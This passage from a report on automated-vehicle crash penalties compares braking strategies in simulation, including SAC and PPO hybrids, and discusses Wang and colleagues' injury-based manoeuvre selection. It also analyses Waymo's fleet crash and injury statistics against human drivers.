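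A second test covered 10,000 scenarios with random speeds between 65 and 79 km/h. It added a strategy in which the middle vehicle brakes as hard as possible, and it used hybrids built on two common learning algorithms, SAC and PPO.

| Strategy for the middle vehicle | Scenarios with a collision | Average harm | Harm per scenario with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest braking | 9,391 | 33.59 | 35.8 |
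| Formula | 8,520 | 9.88 | 11.6 |
| Hybrid with SAC | 5,896 | 5.70 | 9.7 |
| Hybrid with PPO | 5,974 | 5.62 | 9.4 |

Replacing the hardest braking with the formula prevented 9 per cent of the collisions but 71 per cent of the harm. Most of the benefit came from making crashes less severe, which a count of collisions does not measure. Hard braking does badly here because the middle vehicle starts braking earlier than the one behind it and has stronger brakes, so the last vehicle runs into it at speed.

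The hybrids reduced both collisions and harm further. Part of that gain must come from the learned policy's ability to change its braking from moment to moment, which the formula cannot do. In one scenario, the PPO agent briefly sped up to get away from the vehicle behind before braking fully. The SAC agent, trained on the same reward, slowed down for most of that scenario. This difference is another reason to repeat any comparison of penalties with more than one algorithm.

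The designer could easily add a uniform penalty to this experiment by replacing the squared closing speed with a constant, scaled to keep the average penalty the same, and leaving the other terms alone. With such short gaps many collisions can't be avoided, so the two penalties ought to lead to different braking. The designer should keep the fixed bonus for avoiding every collision in both versions but try several sizes of it, because a large bonus makes even the speed-based penalty behave more like a uniform one.

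### Moving the impact away from the driver

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Human injury-based safety decision of automated vehicles*, tested a car that uses more than speed to predict injury. They trained a neural network on American crash records from 2004 to 2015 to predict how badly a driver would be hurt. Its inputs include the collision speed and angle, the point of impact, the driver's characteristics, and the seat belt and airbags. Just before a crash, the program simulates a fixed set of braking, accelerating and steering commands and picks the one with the lowest predicted injury score. It doesn't learn a policy from rewards, but the score it minimises is the same kind of quantity as an injury-based penalty.

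The test scenes were simulated reconstructions of 200 real crashes between two cars. Each car followed its original path until the program took over, between 0.1 and 1 second before the collision. When the program controlled one car and had half a second left, it lowered the predicted injury score by a median of 29.4 per cent compared with the human driver (range 2.1 to 76.0 per cent). When it controlled both cars and they shared their plans by radio, it avoided 55.5 per cent of the crashes. Emergency braking did worst of the strategies tested.

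A penalty based on delta-v alone would miss the effect of where a car is struck, as one crash shows. When the program controlled both cars without radio contact, it reduced delta-v from 4.60 to 2.76 m/s. With radio contact, delta-v was slightly higher, at 2.93 m/s, but the driver was better protected because the other car no longer struck the driver's position directly. A designer using Joksch's curve would have preferred the result without radio contact. Evans's finding that the driver of a car struck in the side is much more likely to die than the driver of the car that hits it also suggests that the point of impact matters.

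This extra detail can also cause new mistakes. Wang and colleagues assumed that each car carried only a driver, so in some crashes the program shifted the impact further towards the passenger side, which would be a bad choice if someone were sitting there. The injury model also leaves out pedestrians and cyclists. They point out that a car protecting only its own occupants might steer into a group of pedestrians to avoid hitting another vehicle.

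Even between two cars, the benefits were uneven. In one crash the program protected only the car it controlled, lowering that driver's injury score by 22.1 per cent and raising the other driver's by 19.6 per cent. In another it minimised the two drivers' combined score, which fell by 40.6 per cent, but one driver's score was still 23.1 per cent higher than in the original crash.

The size of the improvement is uncertain for two reasons. The program chose each manoeuvre with the same injury model that scored it, so it tended to pick manoeuvres whose danger the model underestimated. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest choosing with one model and scoring with another, independent one, which would also be good practice for testing trained policies. The sample also consists entirely of crashes that human drivers failed to avoid, so it can't show whether the program would sometimes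 turn a near miss into a crash.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of counting injuries either. As in Porav and Newman's comparison, the baseline was emergency braking, which can't steer, so the program had more options as well as a different goal. A fair baseline would have the same set of manoeuvres, choose the one least likely to end in a collision, and choose at random if they would all end in one.

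### Crashes and injuries on real roads

The records of driverless fleets cover far more driving than any of these experiments, and the results depend on which crashes one counts. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers. They read the incident descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years.

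Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 and leaves freeways out of the human figures. It counts crashes by their worst injury:

| Crashes counted | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|
| Police-reportable, by Teoh and colleagues' count | −68% |
| Any injury, by Waymo's count | −82% |
| Serious injury or death, by Waymo's count | −95% |

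The first row comes from a different study with a different method, so severity may not be the only reason it differs from the others. The second and third rows are easier to compare. They correspond to about 183 Waymo injury crashes, of which about 3 (1.6 per cent) were serious or fatal. Among the human injury crashes expected over the same distance, the share is 5.7 per cent. Waymo's injury crashes therefore seem to be less severe as well as rarer, though its percentage is based on only about three crashes. Waymo also raises the human injury figure to allow for unreported crashes but doesn't do the same for serious injuries.

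Most contacts in the fleet's record are minor. Teoh and colleagues judged only 22 per cent of all reported incidents with highly automated vehicles to be police-reportable, or possibly so. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's velocity changed by less than 1 mph (1.6 km/h). If Waymo applied a uniform penalty to every collision in that set, these minor ones would account for 41 per cent of the total penalty. An injury-based penalty for them would be close to zero, because on Joksch's curve each occupant's risk of death in such a collision is below one in 25 million.

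The Waymo fleet's weakest result is in being hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 per cent less often. These figures are inconsistent with the worry that cautious automated cars would be hit from behind more often than human drivers. Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of all injury crashes in Waymo's data. The severity of such a crash depends largely on the driver behind, and the car in front can influence it only through how and when it brakes.

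The low share of serious injuries may not come from an injury-based penalty, because cars that drive more slowly, see hazards earlier or keep larger gaps would produce the same pattern under a uniform penalty. All the penalties discussed so far come from research simulators. Even if an operator published the penalty it uses, its fleet record couldn't show the penalty's effect, because no second fleet has the same sensors and software but a different penalty. An operator could get closer to an answer by training two versions of its software, one with each type of penalty, replaying the same recorded emergencies with both, and publishing the impact speeds.
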